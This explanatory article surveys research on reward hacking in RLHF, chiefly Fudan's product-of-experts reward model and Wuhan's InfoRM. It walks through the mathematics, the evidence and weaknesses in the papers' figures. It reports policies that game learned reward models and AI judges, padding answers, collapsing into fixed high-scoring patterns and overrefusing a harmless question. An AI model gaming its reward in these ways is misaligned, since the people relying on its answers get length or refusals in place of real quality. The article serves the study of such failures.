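# Chinese research on reward hacking, length bias and overoptimization in RLHF

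## How a language model comes to exploit its reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers in pairs, a second model called the reward model learns to predict which answer they will pick, and the language model then trains to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The method suits tasks where nobody can write down a formula for a good answer but most people can tell which of two they like better. Its weak point is the reward model, which developers fit to a limited number of comparisons. The reward model therefore contains errors, and a language model that trains against it for long enough can learn to write answers that score well for reasons people do not care about. Researchers call this reward hacking. In one of the most studied cases, the answers get longer without getting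 better.

Since 2023, Chinese university groups, especially at Fudan University in Shanghai and at Wuhan University, have proposed remedies for reward hacking. They took the training method and the usual way of testing a remedy from earlier work at OpenAI.

### Training in three steps

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the RLHF recipe that turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. In the first step, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), contractors wrote example answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts, producing the SFT model. In the second step, the contractors, about 40 in all, ranked between four and nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model on every pair of answers in each ranking. The reward model is a language model whose last layer has been replaced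 with one that outputs a single number.

In the third step, the SFT model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm updates the SFT model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The model being trained is now called the policy. This step used 31,000 prompts and no human labels, so nobody catches the reward model's errors before they affect the policy.

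To turn choices into scores, the reward model relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that converts two scores into the probability of a choice:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / ( exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂) ) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are two answers to it, and r(x, y) is the score of answer y. The logistic function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the first answer scores 1.2 and the second 0.7, the difference is 0.5 and σ(0.5) is about 0.62, so the model predicts that a labeler will pick the first answer 62% of the time. Scores of 101.2 and 100.7 would give the same prediction, because it depends only on the difference.

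Training adjusts the reward model's parameters, θ, so that the choices people really made come out as probable as possible. That means minimizing the loss

L(θ) = −E log σ( r_θ(x, y_w) − r_θ(x, y_l) )

where y_w is the answer the labeler preferred, y_l is the one the labeler rejected, and E is the average over all comparisons. In the example the loss is 0.47 if the labeler did pick the first answer and 0.97 if the labeler picked the second.

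Now suppose the reward model adds a small bonus for length, 0.01 per token (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the second answer is 80 tokens longer than the first. The second answer's score rises by 0.8 relative to the first's, from 0.7 to 1.5, and the predicted preference for the first answer drops from 62% to 43%. Anything over 50 extra tokens, about two sentences, would reverse the order.

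If labelers picked longer answers somewhat more often, for whatever reason, a reward model can lower its training loss by giving length a bonus, and length is much easier to detect in text than correctness. Testing the model's accuracy on new comparisons does little to reveal this bias, because longer answers are also picked more often there. InstructGPT's reward models predicted their labelers' choices about 72% of the time, roughly as often as the labelers agreed with one another.

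The third step usually uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that raises the probability of answers that scored better than expected and lowers the probability of the rest. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced its main device, clipping, which removes any incentive to push the ratio between an output's new and old probabilities outside a narrow band around 1. This limits how much a single update can change the policy.

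Many small updates still add up, and RLHF therefore has another restraint, the KL penalty, in the objective that the policy maximizes:

J(φ) = E ( r_θ(x, y) − β log( π_φ(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) ) )

The policy π_φ, with parameters φ, gives answer y the probability π_φ(y | x), the SFT model gives it π_SFT(y | x), and β sets the size of the penalty for a difference between them. E is now the average over prompts and over answers that the policy itself writes. The average log ratio of the two probabilities is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) gives two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps answers close to the kind that the reward model saw in training. But a large enough gain in reward can outweigh the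 penalty. With β at 0.05, an answer that the policy has made a hundred times likelier than it was under the SFT model incurs a penalty of 0.05 × log 100, or 0.23, so padding that adds 0.8 to the reward still produces a net gain.

### Proxy score and gold score

The summarization project also provided early evidence from human raters that optimizing too strongly against a reward model can make outputs worse. The researchers trained policies with KL penalties of different strengths and asked labelers to compare the policies' summaries with reference summaries. Light optimization improved the policies' summaries. With further optimization, labelers' ratings fell below the reward model's predictions, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

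Human labels are too expensive for mapping that curve in detail. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true, or "gold", reward. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The team used those labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against the proxies alone and scored the output with both the proxy and gold models.

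The proxy score keeps climbing. The gold score climbs with it for a while, flattens and then falls, which is the pattern that the paper named overoptimization. Gao and colleagues measured the distance travelled as d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and fitted the gold score R with two short formulas (a and b are constants that differ from setup to setup):

R = d (a − b d) for best-of-n sampling, where the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks one

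R = d (a − b log d) for reinforcement learning

In the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b). At twice that distance it is back to zero, so the optimization has produced no net gain. The team chose this formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the decline came later. More labels also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. A larger policy did not overoptimize sooner.

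In these runs, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had drifted, with or without a KL penalty. The penalty therefore worked like early stopping, which weakens the case for relying on it as a cure. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might be sensitive to their settings.

The researchers used answer length to explain the fall. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy learns that longer is better without limit, and the policy soon writes answers so long that this no longer holds. In their other experiments, they had seen very long answers to questions that needed short ones.

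Most simulated tests of a remedy copy this design. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), for example, used a gold model with 7 billion parameters in *InfoRM*, the Wuhan paper on reward models. The design can miss errors in the gold model itself, which matters especially for length. A gold model is also a reward model trained on preference data, and if it too overrates long answers, padding will register as real improvement. Gao and colleagues acknowledged the general point that their setup cannot show a mismatch between the labels and what people actually want.

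How far a policy can safely drift also depends on how much data the proxy was trained on. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They found that the best attainable gain in gold score grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. Drift much beyond log M therefore brings no further gain and risks a decline. More data helps slowly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40%. Their experiments selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model and did not train a policy with PPO, so the formula still needs to be tested with PPO.

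The gap between the two scores persists beyond the small models on which Gao and colleagues found it. Developers now often have a language model grade answers against a written list of criteria. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), when a weak model, GPT-4o-mini, was the training grader, its scores rose sharply on medical and science questions, while those from a stronger panel of graders improved much less and levelled off. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the training grader, the two scores stayed close together. These results all concern errors in a learned reward. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, lists such errors as a separate mechanism from exploiting a programmed test, for instance by writing code that passes only the visible test cases.

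### How much of the gain is length

A longer answer can be better than a short one, since it may include a step or an exception that the short one left out. Length bias in the strict sense is the part of the score that rewards tokens carrying nothing useful. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to separate length from quality by having GPT-4 judge altered versions of its own answers. An answer repeated three times lost to the original, which contained the same information. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail also lost. But when the prompt asked for thorough coverage, the longer answers won, and answers written to be concise came last.

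Reward models do have a length bias. The summarization team asked labelers to improve summaries with small edits, and looked at the edits that made a summary shorter. A separate group of people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) used three public preference datasets to examine how much of RLHF's success came from longer answers. They sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and measured how much the reward rose within each bin after PPO. The rest of the gain had to come from a shift toward longer answers. The share of the gain that arose within bins was 2% on WebGPT, a set of questions with human labels, 27% on RLCD, a set of synthetic dialogues, and 53% on technical questions from Stack Exchange. The Stack Exchange figure probably makes the reward model look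 better than it is, since answers there were already close to the length limit before PPO began.

In another experiment, the policy was trained without the reward model and rewarded only for coming close to a target length. It beat the SFT model in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT and 64% on the dialogues. Ordinary PPO, which used the reward model, beat the SFT model in 58% and 63%.

Those comparisons don't establish that RLHF teaches only length. They were judged by simulated annotators, which Singhal and colleagues suspected of length bias. Picking the longest of eight SFT answers on WebGPT gave longer text than the length-trained policy (141 tokens against 118) but won only 48% of the time, so training on length had changed something besides length. The summarization project, which supervised its labelers closely, had found that controlling for length lowered the rate at which people preferred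 its policy's summaries to the references by about 5 percentage points, to about 65%. The reward model that Singhal and colleagues trained on WebGPT was right on only 61.5% of comparisons, and a reward model that weak may teach a policy little besides length.

Their attempts to fix the problem showed how closely reward and length are linked. Balancing the WebGPT data by length lowered the correlation between the two from 0.72 to −0.13, but accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely above chance. Penalizing length directly often kept PPO from learning at all. In *Loose lips sink ships*, the Fudan paper, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) reported the same link and tried to separate reward from length inside the reward model.

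### Scoring a real run

A real training run has no gold score, and human evaluation is slow and expensive. Researchers therefore commonly show the new policy's answer and a rival's to a strong language model, often OpenAI's GPT-4, and report how often the new policy wins. Miao and colleagues did this in their experiments outside the simulation. But the judge may share the fault under study. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) called this fault verbosity bias and tested for it by padding numbered lists with repetition. The attack worked on every judge to some degree, but much less on GPT-4 than on the others. In one case from Hu and colleagues, about whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 still chose a rambling answer over the concise one that people preferred.

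*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) shows how strongly length can affect scores on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions on which a GPT-4 model compares each answer with a baseline model's. The baseline model's win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 22.9% when it was told to be concise to 64.3% when it was told to be thorough, with nothing else changed. A policy could therefore raise its score substantially by learning only to write longer answers.

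Their remedy is a regression that predicts the judge's verdict on instruction x from three terms:

P(m beats b) = σ( (θ_m − θ_b) + φ tanh(Δ/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) γ_x )

Here θ_m and θ_b are the general quality of the model and the baseline. Δ is the difference in length between their answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is the weight the judge gives to the difference in length. The last term allows for the difficulty of the instruction, γ_x, which affects some models more than others. Setting the middle term to zero and averaging over all instructions gives the length-controlled win rate, an estimate of how often the model would win if both answers were equally long. The range for the same model narrowed to 41.9–51.6%. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

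The correction does not distinguish padding from useful detail, so it may discount some of both. It is still needed, however. Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, compared twelve AI judges with human annotators in seven languages, and ten picked the longer answer more often than people did. The bias varies a good deal by judge. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, padded answers to nearly three times their length and measured the bias as the share of verdicts for the long version minus the share for the short one. Llama 3.3 scored +0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, while GPT-4o was close to neutral and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned slightly toward the shorter text. Win rates from different judges may therefore not measure quite the same thing.

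Formatting influenced most of these judges more than length did. On 30 pairs with the same content, Soumik's two human annotators preferred the version with markdown (headings, bullets, bold type) 57% of the time, while four of the five judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. A length-controlled win rate does not correct for formatting.

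## 2023: Fudan traces failed training runs to a preference for long answers

Repeated failures in PPO training led Fudan's language-processing group to length bias. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) studied which details of PPO matter when the policy is a language model. The team, which included researchers at ByteDance, used 7-billion-parameter models and ran most of these experiments on Chinese data. With a plain version of PPO, the training loss settled and the reward rose, but human raters and GPT-4 did not find the answers better. In what the team called pattern collapse, the policy had fallen into a few fixed patterns that earned unusually high scores.

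Judged by loss and reward alone, such a run would have looked successful, so Zheng and colleagues compared good and bad runs on other measures. They proposed monitoring the average length of the answers, the KL divergence from the SFT model, and perplexity, which is low when the model can predict the text well. Collapsed policies produced uniformly longer answers with lower perplexity. Their rewards also developed a long tail of extreme scores, which did not appear while training was stable.

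Several common adjustments to PPO, such as clipping extreme rewards, only delayed the collapse. A KL penalty with a weight of 0.05 worked best, whereas Anthropic had seen little effect with a weight of 0.001. The team's final recipe, PPO-max, combines the penalty with reward clipping and several smaller changes, and ran for 10,000 steps without collapsing. But length and perplexity moved in the same way early in training whichever adjustment the team used, which Zheng and colleagues took as a possible sign of bias in the reward model.

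They had already seen some of that bias directly. Professional annotators labelled 39,000 pairs of answers for the Chinese reward model, and the team examined the test pairs on which the model and the annotators disagreed most. In these pairs, the answer the model scored higher was notably longer than the one the annotators preferred and tended to contain invented facts. In one pair, about the gymnast Zou Kai, the better answer gave his birth date and birthplace in Sichuan. The longer answer gave the wrong year and province and invented an appearance at the Sydney Olympics, but scored much higher.

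The English reward model, which the team trained on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues, made a different mistake by scoring confident falsehoods above answers that admitted a lack of information. In the printed example, about an Iraqi recipe, the false answer is shorter, so length was not the only bias. Fudan released both reward models in its *MOSS RLHF* code repository as differences from the original LLaMA weights, because the license ruled out full copies.

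The same project gave a reason not to judge a reward model by accuracy alone. After 200 training steps, about a fifth of a pass through the data, the reward models were roughly as accurate as after a full pass. But PPO gave poor results when it started from the 200-step version.

### A score that rises with length

Three months later, in *Loose lips sink ships*, many of the same researchers followed up on the suspicion about the reward model. Shen and colleagues scored 4,000 answers from an SFT model with an ordinary reward model trained on HH-RLHF and found that longer answers tended to score higher. They call the correlation strong, but their coefficients are modest. On the HH-RLHF evaluation sets, the Spearman correlation, which compares the ranking by length with the ranking by score, was between 0.18 and 0.39 for the three ordinary reward models. Singhal and colleagues had found a correlation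 of 0.72 on WebGPT.

The training data favors long answers only slightly. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that preferred answers in HH-RLHF average 956 characters and rejected ones 940. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) at the University of Science and Technology of China examined rm-static, a version of the same data that Fudan also used, and found that the preferred answer was longer in 58% of the test pairs. This slight imbalance is enough to mislead a reward model. An ordinary reward model they trained from Qwen2.5-7B was right on 81% of the pairs in which people preferred the longer answer and on 57% of those in which they preferred the shorter. With Gemma2-9B the figures were 81% and 48%, the second slightly below chance.

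Shen and colleagues explain the link with a causal diagram. The content of the prompt and answer, (x, y), influences the reward that people's choices reflect. Length, z, is a separate factor that may be correlated with content, either because the two share a cause or because annotators favored long answers when the data was collected. Another factor, η, represents the annotators' other prejudices and errors. The reward model is fitted to choices affected by all of these factors, so it can learn a function r̂(x, y, z) in which length affects the reward independently of content.

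The paper calls length a confounder, but strictly a confounder is a common cause of two other things, and an answer's length does not cause its content. The writer's thoroughness would fit the definition better, since it produces both more detail and more words. If thoroughness makes answers both longer and better, a method that removes everything correlated with length will also remove some quality.

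Fudan's training method does not formally use the diagram. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) later applied the causal idea to the training data by constructing pairs with similar content but different lengths, and pairs with similar lengths but different content.

### Training two experts and discarding one

Fudan's remedy is a product of experts (PoE), which combines two models' predictions by multiplying their probabilities. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer had used the technique against known biases in language datasets in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (2019). They gave one model only the biased features, such as a tell-tale word, and trained a second model so that the product of the two fitted the labels. Since the first model already accounts for whatever the bias can predict, learning it again in the second would do little to improve the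 fit. After training, they kept only the second model.

In Fudan's version, the main expert is a 7-billion-parameter reward model that starts from the SFT model. The bias expert starts from the 560-million-parameter version of BLOOMZ, an open multilingual language model. Both read the full prompt and answer, so the bias expert could in principle learn anything the main expert can. Shen and colleagues use three handicaps to make it learn only length.

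The bias expert has three handicaps: it is small, it has a higher learning rate than the main expert, and its input is noisy. A higher learning rate means that each training step changes the model's parameters more, and earlier research had suggested that small models with high learning rates pick up simple, coarse patterns. Fudan described the bias expert's rate as typically three times the main expert's, but the listed settings, 8 × 10⁻⁶ and 5 × 10⁻⁶, differ by a factor of only 1.6. Fudan added the noise, which was random and Gaussian, to the bias expert's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token. This blurs which words the answer contains but leaves the number of tokens unchanged, so length should be the easiest thing left to learn. Fudan did not report how strong the noise was.

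When PPO begins, the team discards the bias expert and uses only the main expert to compute the reward, so the method adds some computation to reward model training but none to PPO.

The paper combines the two experts with this formula:

r̂(x, y) = Softmax( log r_main(x, y) + log r_bias(x, y) )

It cannot mean what it says, because reward scores can be negative and a negative number has no real logarithm. Fudan's ordinary BLOOMZ reward model gave every policy a negative average score on HH-RLHF. The formula does work in Clark and colleagues, where the logarithms apply to the probabilities of the possible labels. For two answers, the possible labels are that the first is better and that the second is better. The logarithms must therefore apply to each expert's probability that an answer wins, or equivalently to the exponential of its score. If p is the main expert's probability that the first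 answer wins and b is the bias expert's, the combined probability is

p b / ( p b + (1 − p)(1 − b) ) = σ( Δ_main + Δ_bias )

where each Δ is that expert's score for the first answer minus its score for the second. With p = 0.6 and b = 0.7, the combined probability is 0.42 / (0.42 + 0.12), or about 0.78.

Multiplying the probabilities thus amounts to adding the scores, and the joint loss becomes

L = −E log σ( r_main(x, y_w) + r_bias(x, y_w) − r_main(x, y_l) − r_bias(x, y_l) )

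with y_w again the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one. The paper instead prints the usual loss with r̂ in place of r. If r̂ really were the output of a softmax, it would lie between 0 and 1, and the loss on a pair could never fall below 0.31 however sure the experts were. Adding the scores is the more plausible reading.

Joint training should keep length out of the main expert because the bias expert can account for it instead. Each pair pulls on the main expert in proportion to one minus the probability that the combined model gives to the label. If people preferred the longer answer in 58 of 100 pairs, an ordinary reward model that starts with no preference gives every label a probability of 0.5. The total pull is then 29 toward longer answers and 21 toward shorter ones, so the model learns a bonus for length. If a bias expert already gives the longer answer a 58% chance, the 58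 pairs pull with a strength of 0.42 each and the other 42 with a strength of 0.58 each. Both totals come to 24.4, so there is no net pull on the main expert to favor longer answers.

The calculation assumes that the bias expert has learned only length. The loss does not enforce this, because it depends only on the sum of the two experts' scores and stays the same if a length bonus moves from one expert to the other. Some of the ability to recognize a correct answer can move into the bias expert in the same way, and the policy then loses the benefit of that ability when the bias expert is discarded. The derivation in Clark and colleagues also requires the bias and the remaining features to be independent once the label is known. Length is unlikely to meet this condition, because useful detail takes up words.

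### What the bias expert learned

Shen and colleagues say that their bias expert relies mainly on length, but they do not report its accuracy separately for pairs in which people preferred the longer answer and for other pairs. Those figures would make it easy to check whether the expert had learned only length, because an expert that had would be right on nearly every pair in the first group and wrong on nearly every pair in the second. Without them, the evidence has to come from the paper's other results.

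In a comparison of model sizes, a bias expert with 560 million parameters was right on 56.4% of pairs. Always picking the longer answer would be right on about 58%, based on the count for rm-static. This expert may well have learned little besides length, though it may also have learned other weak cues. A bias expert with 7.1 billion parameters was right on 66.7%, far more than always picking the longer answer would achieve. Size therefore seems to matter, and a large bias expert learns a good deal about content.

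The paper's figures are inconsistent. In the same comparison, the main expert's accuracy rises from 57.1% to 67.5%, and it is unclear whether the main expert also grew. If it stayed at 7 billion parameters, pairing it with the small bias expert lowered its accuracy by about ten points. If both experts grew together, the comparison does not cover the pairing that Fudan describes.

The ablation experiment, which adds the parts of the method one at a time, raises the same doubt. The bias expert's accuracy there is 66.6% to 66.7%, which matches the 7.1-billion-parameter version and is ten points above the small one, so the ablation may have used a bias expert as large as the main expert. Adding noise to the bias expert's input lowered its accuracy only from 66.73% to 66.58%. Noise that hid the meaning of the text should have lowered it toward 58%, so most of the meaning remained, at least in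 this experiment.

Shen and colleagues also trained a policy with the bias expert as its only source of reward. On HH-RLHF, the policy's answers averaged 684 characters, about the same as the 689 from ordinary PPO. A reward that measured only length would probably produce very long answers, so the result doesn't support the idea that the bias expert detects length alone. It isn't conclusive, though, because the KL penalty and reward clipping may have limited the answers' length.

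Zhao and colleagues later avoided the problem by giving their bias model only the answer's length, so it could not learn anything about content. It can still fit a curve, which was nearly straight up to about 100 tokens and then flattened or, in some cases, turned down. Training then pushes the reward model's scores to be uncorrelated with that curve. With Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy fell from 81% to 74% on pairs in which people preferred the longer answer and rose from 57% to 66% on the others. Overall accuracy fell by 0.4 points.

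### Shorter answers after PPO

Fudan tested PoE with three starting models, labelled BLOOMZ, LLaMA and Alpaca (a fine-tuned LLaMA), on 4,608 prompts from HH-RLHF and 2,304 from rm-static. All PPO runs used a KL penalty with a weight of 0.05, so any growth in length happened despite it. The paper's lengths have no unit, but they must be characters, since the policies could write at most 512 tokens.

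| Starting model and prompts | Before PPO | Ordinary PPO | PPO with PoE | Share of growth removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ, HH-RLHF | 502 | 513 | 507 | 55% |
| LLaMA, HH-RLHF | 468 | 503 | 485 | 51% |
| Alpaca, HH-RLHF | 513 | 689 | 586 | 59% |
| BLOOMZ, rm-static | 494 | 517 | 501 | 70% |
| LLaMA, rm-static | 473 | 513 | 489 | 60% |
| Alpaca, rm-static | 532 | 721 | 617 | 55% |

PoE removed between half and 70% of the growth in answer length in every case, but only Alpaca's answers had grown much without it. For BLOOMZ on HH-RLHF, the difference was six characters, about one word. The evidence for PoE therefore comes mainly from Alpaca, whose answers kept getting longer throughout training with ordinary PPO, but grew a little with PoE and then levelled off.

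Some of the extra length may have come from answers that continued past their natural end rather than padding. In one printed example, the user writes "kill all politicians". The ordinary PPO policy replies and then writes both sides of an invented conversation, for 962 characters. The PoE policy objects in 294 characters and stops. Shen and colleagues attribute the PPO policy's failure to overoptimization and suspect that it had lost some of its ability to follow instructions. A few such failures would raise the average length even if the other answers hadn't changed.

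The Spearman correlation between reward and length fell from 0.387 to 0.235 for BLOOMZ, from 0.179 to 0.135 for Alpaca, and only from 0.263 to 0.242 for LLaMA. These coefficients also poorly predicted how much answers would lengthen under PPO. Alpaca's answers grew the most despite its having the weakest correlation, and answers from BLOOMZ, which had the strongest initial correlation, hardly grew. A correlation measured on a fixed set of answers does not show how much reward a policy can gain by moving to lengths it rarely used before.

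An appendix reports a summarization experiment on the KL penalty that did not involve PoE. Without the penalty, the average summary length rose from 51 to 220, and GPT-4 preferred the version trained with the penalty by 58% to 42%.

### Reward scores and human verdicts

The accuracy of the BLOOMZ reward model rose from 66.94% to 67.11% with PoE, and to 67.53% once the team also added noise. (The paper labels these rows "w/o", which presumably stands for "with", since one of them lists an accuracy for the bias expert, which exists only with PoE.) The paper calls the improvement of 0.6 points significant. But HH-RLHF has only about 8,500 pairs outside its main training set, and on a test of that size the standard error of a single accuracy figure is half a point. Given what Zheng and colleagues had seen with their 200-step reward models, a small gain in accuracy is weak evidence either way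 about how PPO will turn out.

Shen and colleagues also scored each policy's answers with five reward models: ordinary and PoE versions built on LLaMA and BLOOMZ, and a third-party model built on GPT-J. They report that PoE gives higher rewards and shorter answers, but in their results table, the LLaMA policy trained with PoE scored below the one trained with ordinary PPO under all five reward models, on both sets of prompts. Across all three starting models, PoE scored higher in 11 of 30 comparisons, seven with BLOOMZ and four with Alpaca.

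The two ordinary reward models overrate length, so they can give a shorter answer a lower score even when it is no worse. The two PoE reward models also gave the LLaMA policy lower scores, and length bias is a weaker explanation there because Fudan built them to be less sensitive to length. The GPT-J model, the only one from outside the project, scored the PoE policy lower in all six comparisons, though two of the gaps on rm-static were only 0.002.

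The results for the policy trained on the bias expert alone are less favorable to PoE. On rm-static, both PoE reward models scored its answers above those of the PoE policy, by 3.85 to 3.43 for the LLaMA version and 1.23 to 0.97 for the BLOOMZ version. Either the bias expert had learned something about quality, or the main experts still shared some of its biases. The GPT-J scores support the second explanation. GPT-J gave this policy 0.152, below even the SFT model's 0.193. The policy's answers were a third longer than the SFT model's, so GPT-J was not simply rewarding length here. The evidence on HH-RLHF is more mixed, because only the LLaMA version of the PoE reward model scored the bias-trained policy higher.

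Shen and colleagues had people compare the Alpaca policies' answers on HH-RLHF, counting a win as one point and a tie as half. PoE scored 57.5% against ordinary PPO. It scored 59.6% with GPT-4 as the judge and 61.4% with the simulated annotators of AlpacaFarm, a toolkit for testing RLHF methods. AI judges tend to favor long answers, but PoE's were shorter, which makes their preference for PoE more convincing than usual. Shen and colleagues don't report the number of human comparisons but acknowledge that it was small. If there were no ties, distinguishing 57.5% from an even split at the 5% level would take about 170 comparisons.

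Human judges gave PoE only 54.2% against the SFT model. Together, the two human results suggest that ordinary PPO had made Alpaca slightly worse, because under the Bradley-Terry formula the PPO model would win about 47% of comparisons with the SFT model. Much of PoE's advantage over ordinary PPO may therefore have come from not making the model worse. PPO-max had done better in the earlier project, where people preferred the English policy to its SFT model on 44% of helpfulness prompts and the SFT model on 30%.

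Shen and colleagues also used perplexity, measured with GPT-2, an older language model, as an indicator of quality. The PoE policies had lower perplexity than the ordinary ones in all six cases. This could mean their text was more fluent, but it doesn't establish that on its own, because Zheng and colleagues had found that perplexity also falls when a policy collapses into fixed patterns. Collapse seems unlikely here, since the PoE policies did not show its other symptom, ever longer answers.

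Shen and colleagues are more cautious in their limitations section than in their summary, writing that PoE reduces length bias to some extent but may not eliminate it. They tested it on only two datasets and were unsure whether the same bias would appear in larger ones. Other teams tested PoE later.

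## 2024: Wuhan University builds a reward model with an information bottleneck

Fudan's product of experts removes only one bias, and only as far as the bias expert learns it. In February 2024, a group led by Wuhan University, with coauthors in Sydney, Singapore and at Fudan, proposed a reward model called InfoRM that is meant to drop irrelevant features without anyone listing them. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling* (Miao, Zhang et al., 2024) first presented it as a remedy for two other problems, reward models that do badly on unfamiliar text and training labels that contradict one another because annotators agree only about 60% to 70% of the time. Length bias became the main example in the final version, published at the NeurIPS conference later that year.

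### Why length alone looked too narrow

The final paper starts from the fact that many different scoring rules can fit the same preference comparisons, even in a large dataset. Training settles on a rule with a low loss, whether or not it is the one people had in mind. Miao and colleagues call this reward misgeneralization. If annotators tend to pick the more detailed answer, their choices may also correlate with length, list items and a confident tone, and a reward model can lower its loss by rewarding any mixture of these. Miao and colleagues therefore object to remedies aimed only at length, including Fudan's, because they leave the other features in place and don't address the underlying cause.

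One of the paper's examples supports the objection. When a user asked for information about keeping a chinchilla, a policy trained with PPO against an ordinary reward model refused on ethical grounds and advised the user to seek help and support. The reward model was trained on HH-RLHF, which includes many conversations where refusing was right, so it probably learned to overrate refusals. A length correction might have shortened this answer, but it would still have lacked the information the user asked for.

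### Measuring what the reward model keeps

InfoRM compresses the text before scoring it. An encoder turns the prompt and answer, X, into a short list of numbers, S, and a decoder computes the score from S alone, so anything S leaves out cannot affect the score. Training favors an S that predicts the human label, Y, and penalizes other information S keeps about the text.

Both parts of that rule use mutual information. I(A; B) is the average amount by which learning B reduces uncertainty about A, and it is zero if the two are independent. It can be measured in nats, and the outcome of a fair coin toss has log 2, or 0.693, nats of uncertainty. The labeler's choice between two answers is equally uncertain before anyone reads them. In rm-static, people preferred the longer answer in 58% of test pairs, so knowing which answer is longer reduces the uncertainty by only 0.013 nats, to 0.680. A feature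 that picked the preferred answer 80% of the time would reduce it by 0.193 nats.

InfoRM's objective is to maximize

I(S; Y) − β I(X; S | Y)

The first term is what the code reveals about the label. The second is what the code reveals about the text once the label is already known, which is how Miao and colleagues define information irrelevant to human preference. The number β sets the price of a nat of irrelevant information. (It has nothing to do with the β of the KL penalty in PPO.)

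Nobody can compute these quantities directly, because X ranges over all possible texts. *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) had shown how to train a neural network on computable bounds instead, and the Wuhan group adapted this method to ranked pairs.

For the first term, the decoder predicts the label from the code. Better predictions require the code to contain more information about the label, so the decoder's average log probability for the true label is a lower bound on I(S; Y), up to a constant. With the Bradley-Terry formula, this average is the log σ term of an ordinary reward model.

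The second term takes two steps. The encoder reads the text but never the label, so whatever the code reveals about the label must have come from the text. It follows that

I(X; S) = I(S; Y) + I(X; S | Y)

Mutual information is never negative, so I(X; S) is at least as large as I(X; S | Y), and keeping the first small also keeps the second small. The February proof reaches the same inequality from the odd assumption that the label depends on the text only through the code, although annotators read the text and never see the code. *On the Difference Between the Information Bottleneck and the Deep Information Bottleneck* (2019) uses the correct assumption, that the code depends only on the text.

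The larger quantity includes useful information, so the model now pays for that as well. This turns out to matter little. Substituting the equation above gives

I(S; Y) − β I(X; S) = (1 − β) I(S; Y) − β I(X; S | Y)

which, at β = 0.1, ranks codes exactly as the original objective would with β = 0.11.

The second step uses the fact that I(X; S) equals the average KL divergence between the distribution of codes for one text and the distribution of codes over all texts. The distribution over all texts still cannot be computed, so InfoRM replaces it with a fixed distribution r(S), a Gaussian (bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every dimension. Replacing the true distribution with a different one can only increase the average divergence, so the result is again an upper bound.

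### From the bounds to a loss

The encoder is a language model with a new last layer. For each of the code's dimensions, typically 128, the layer outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation τ, and the value for that dimension is drawn at random from the Gaussian they define. The randomness is needed because a single number could otherwise hold unlimited information in its decimal places.

A random draw poses a problem for training, however, because it has no derivative with respect to μ and τ, and gradient descent needs one. The reparameterization trick gets around this by writing the draw as

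s = μ(x) + τ(x) ε

where ε comes from a standard Gaussian that does not depend on the model. For any given ε, the code s now changes smoothly with μ and τ, and the error signal can pass through it to the encoder. If g is the decoder, a small neural network that turns a code into a score, the loss to be minimized is

L = −E log σ( g(s_w) − g(s_l) ) + β E ( KL[ p(S | x_w), r(S) ] + KL[ p(S | x_l), r(S) ] )

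Here x_w is the prompt with the preferred answer, x_l is the prompt with the rejected answer, and s_w and s_l are their codes. When β is zero, only the usual loss remains, computed from the noisy codes.

The KL terms have a simple formula. Each dimension contributes

½ ( μ² + τ² − 1 − log τ² )

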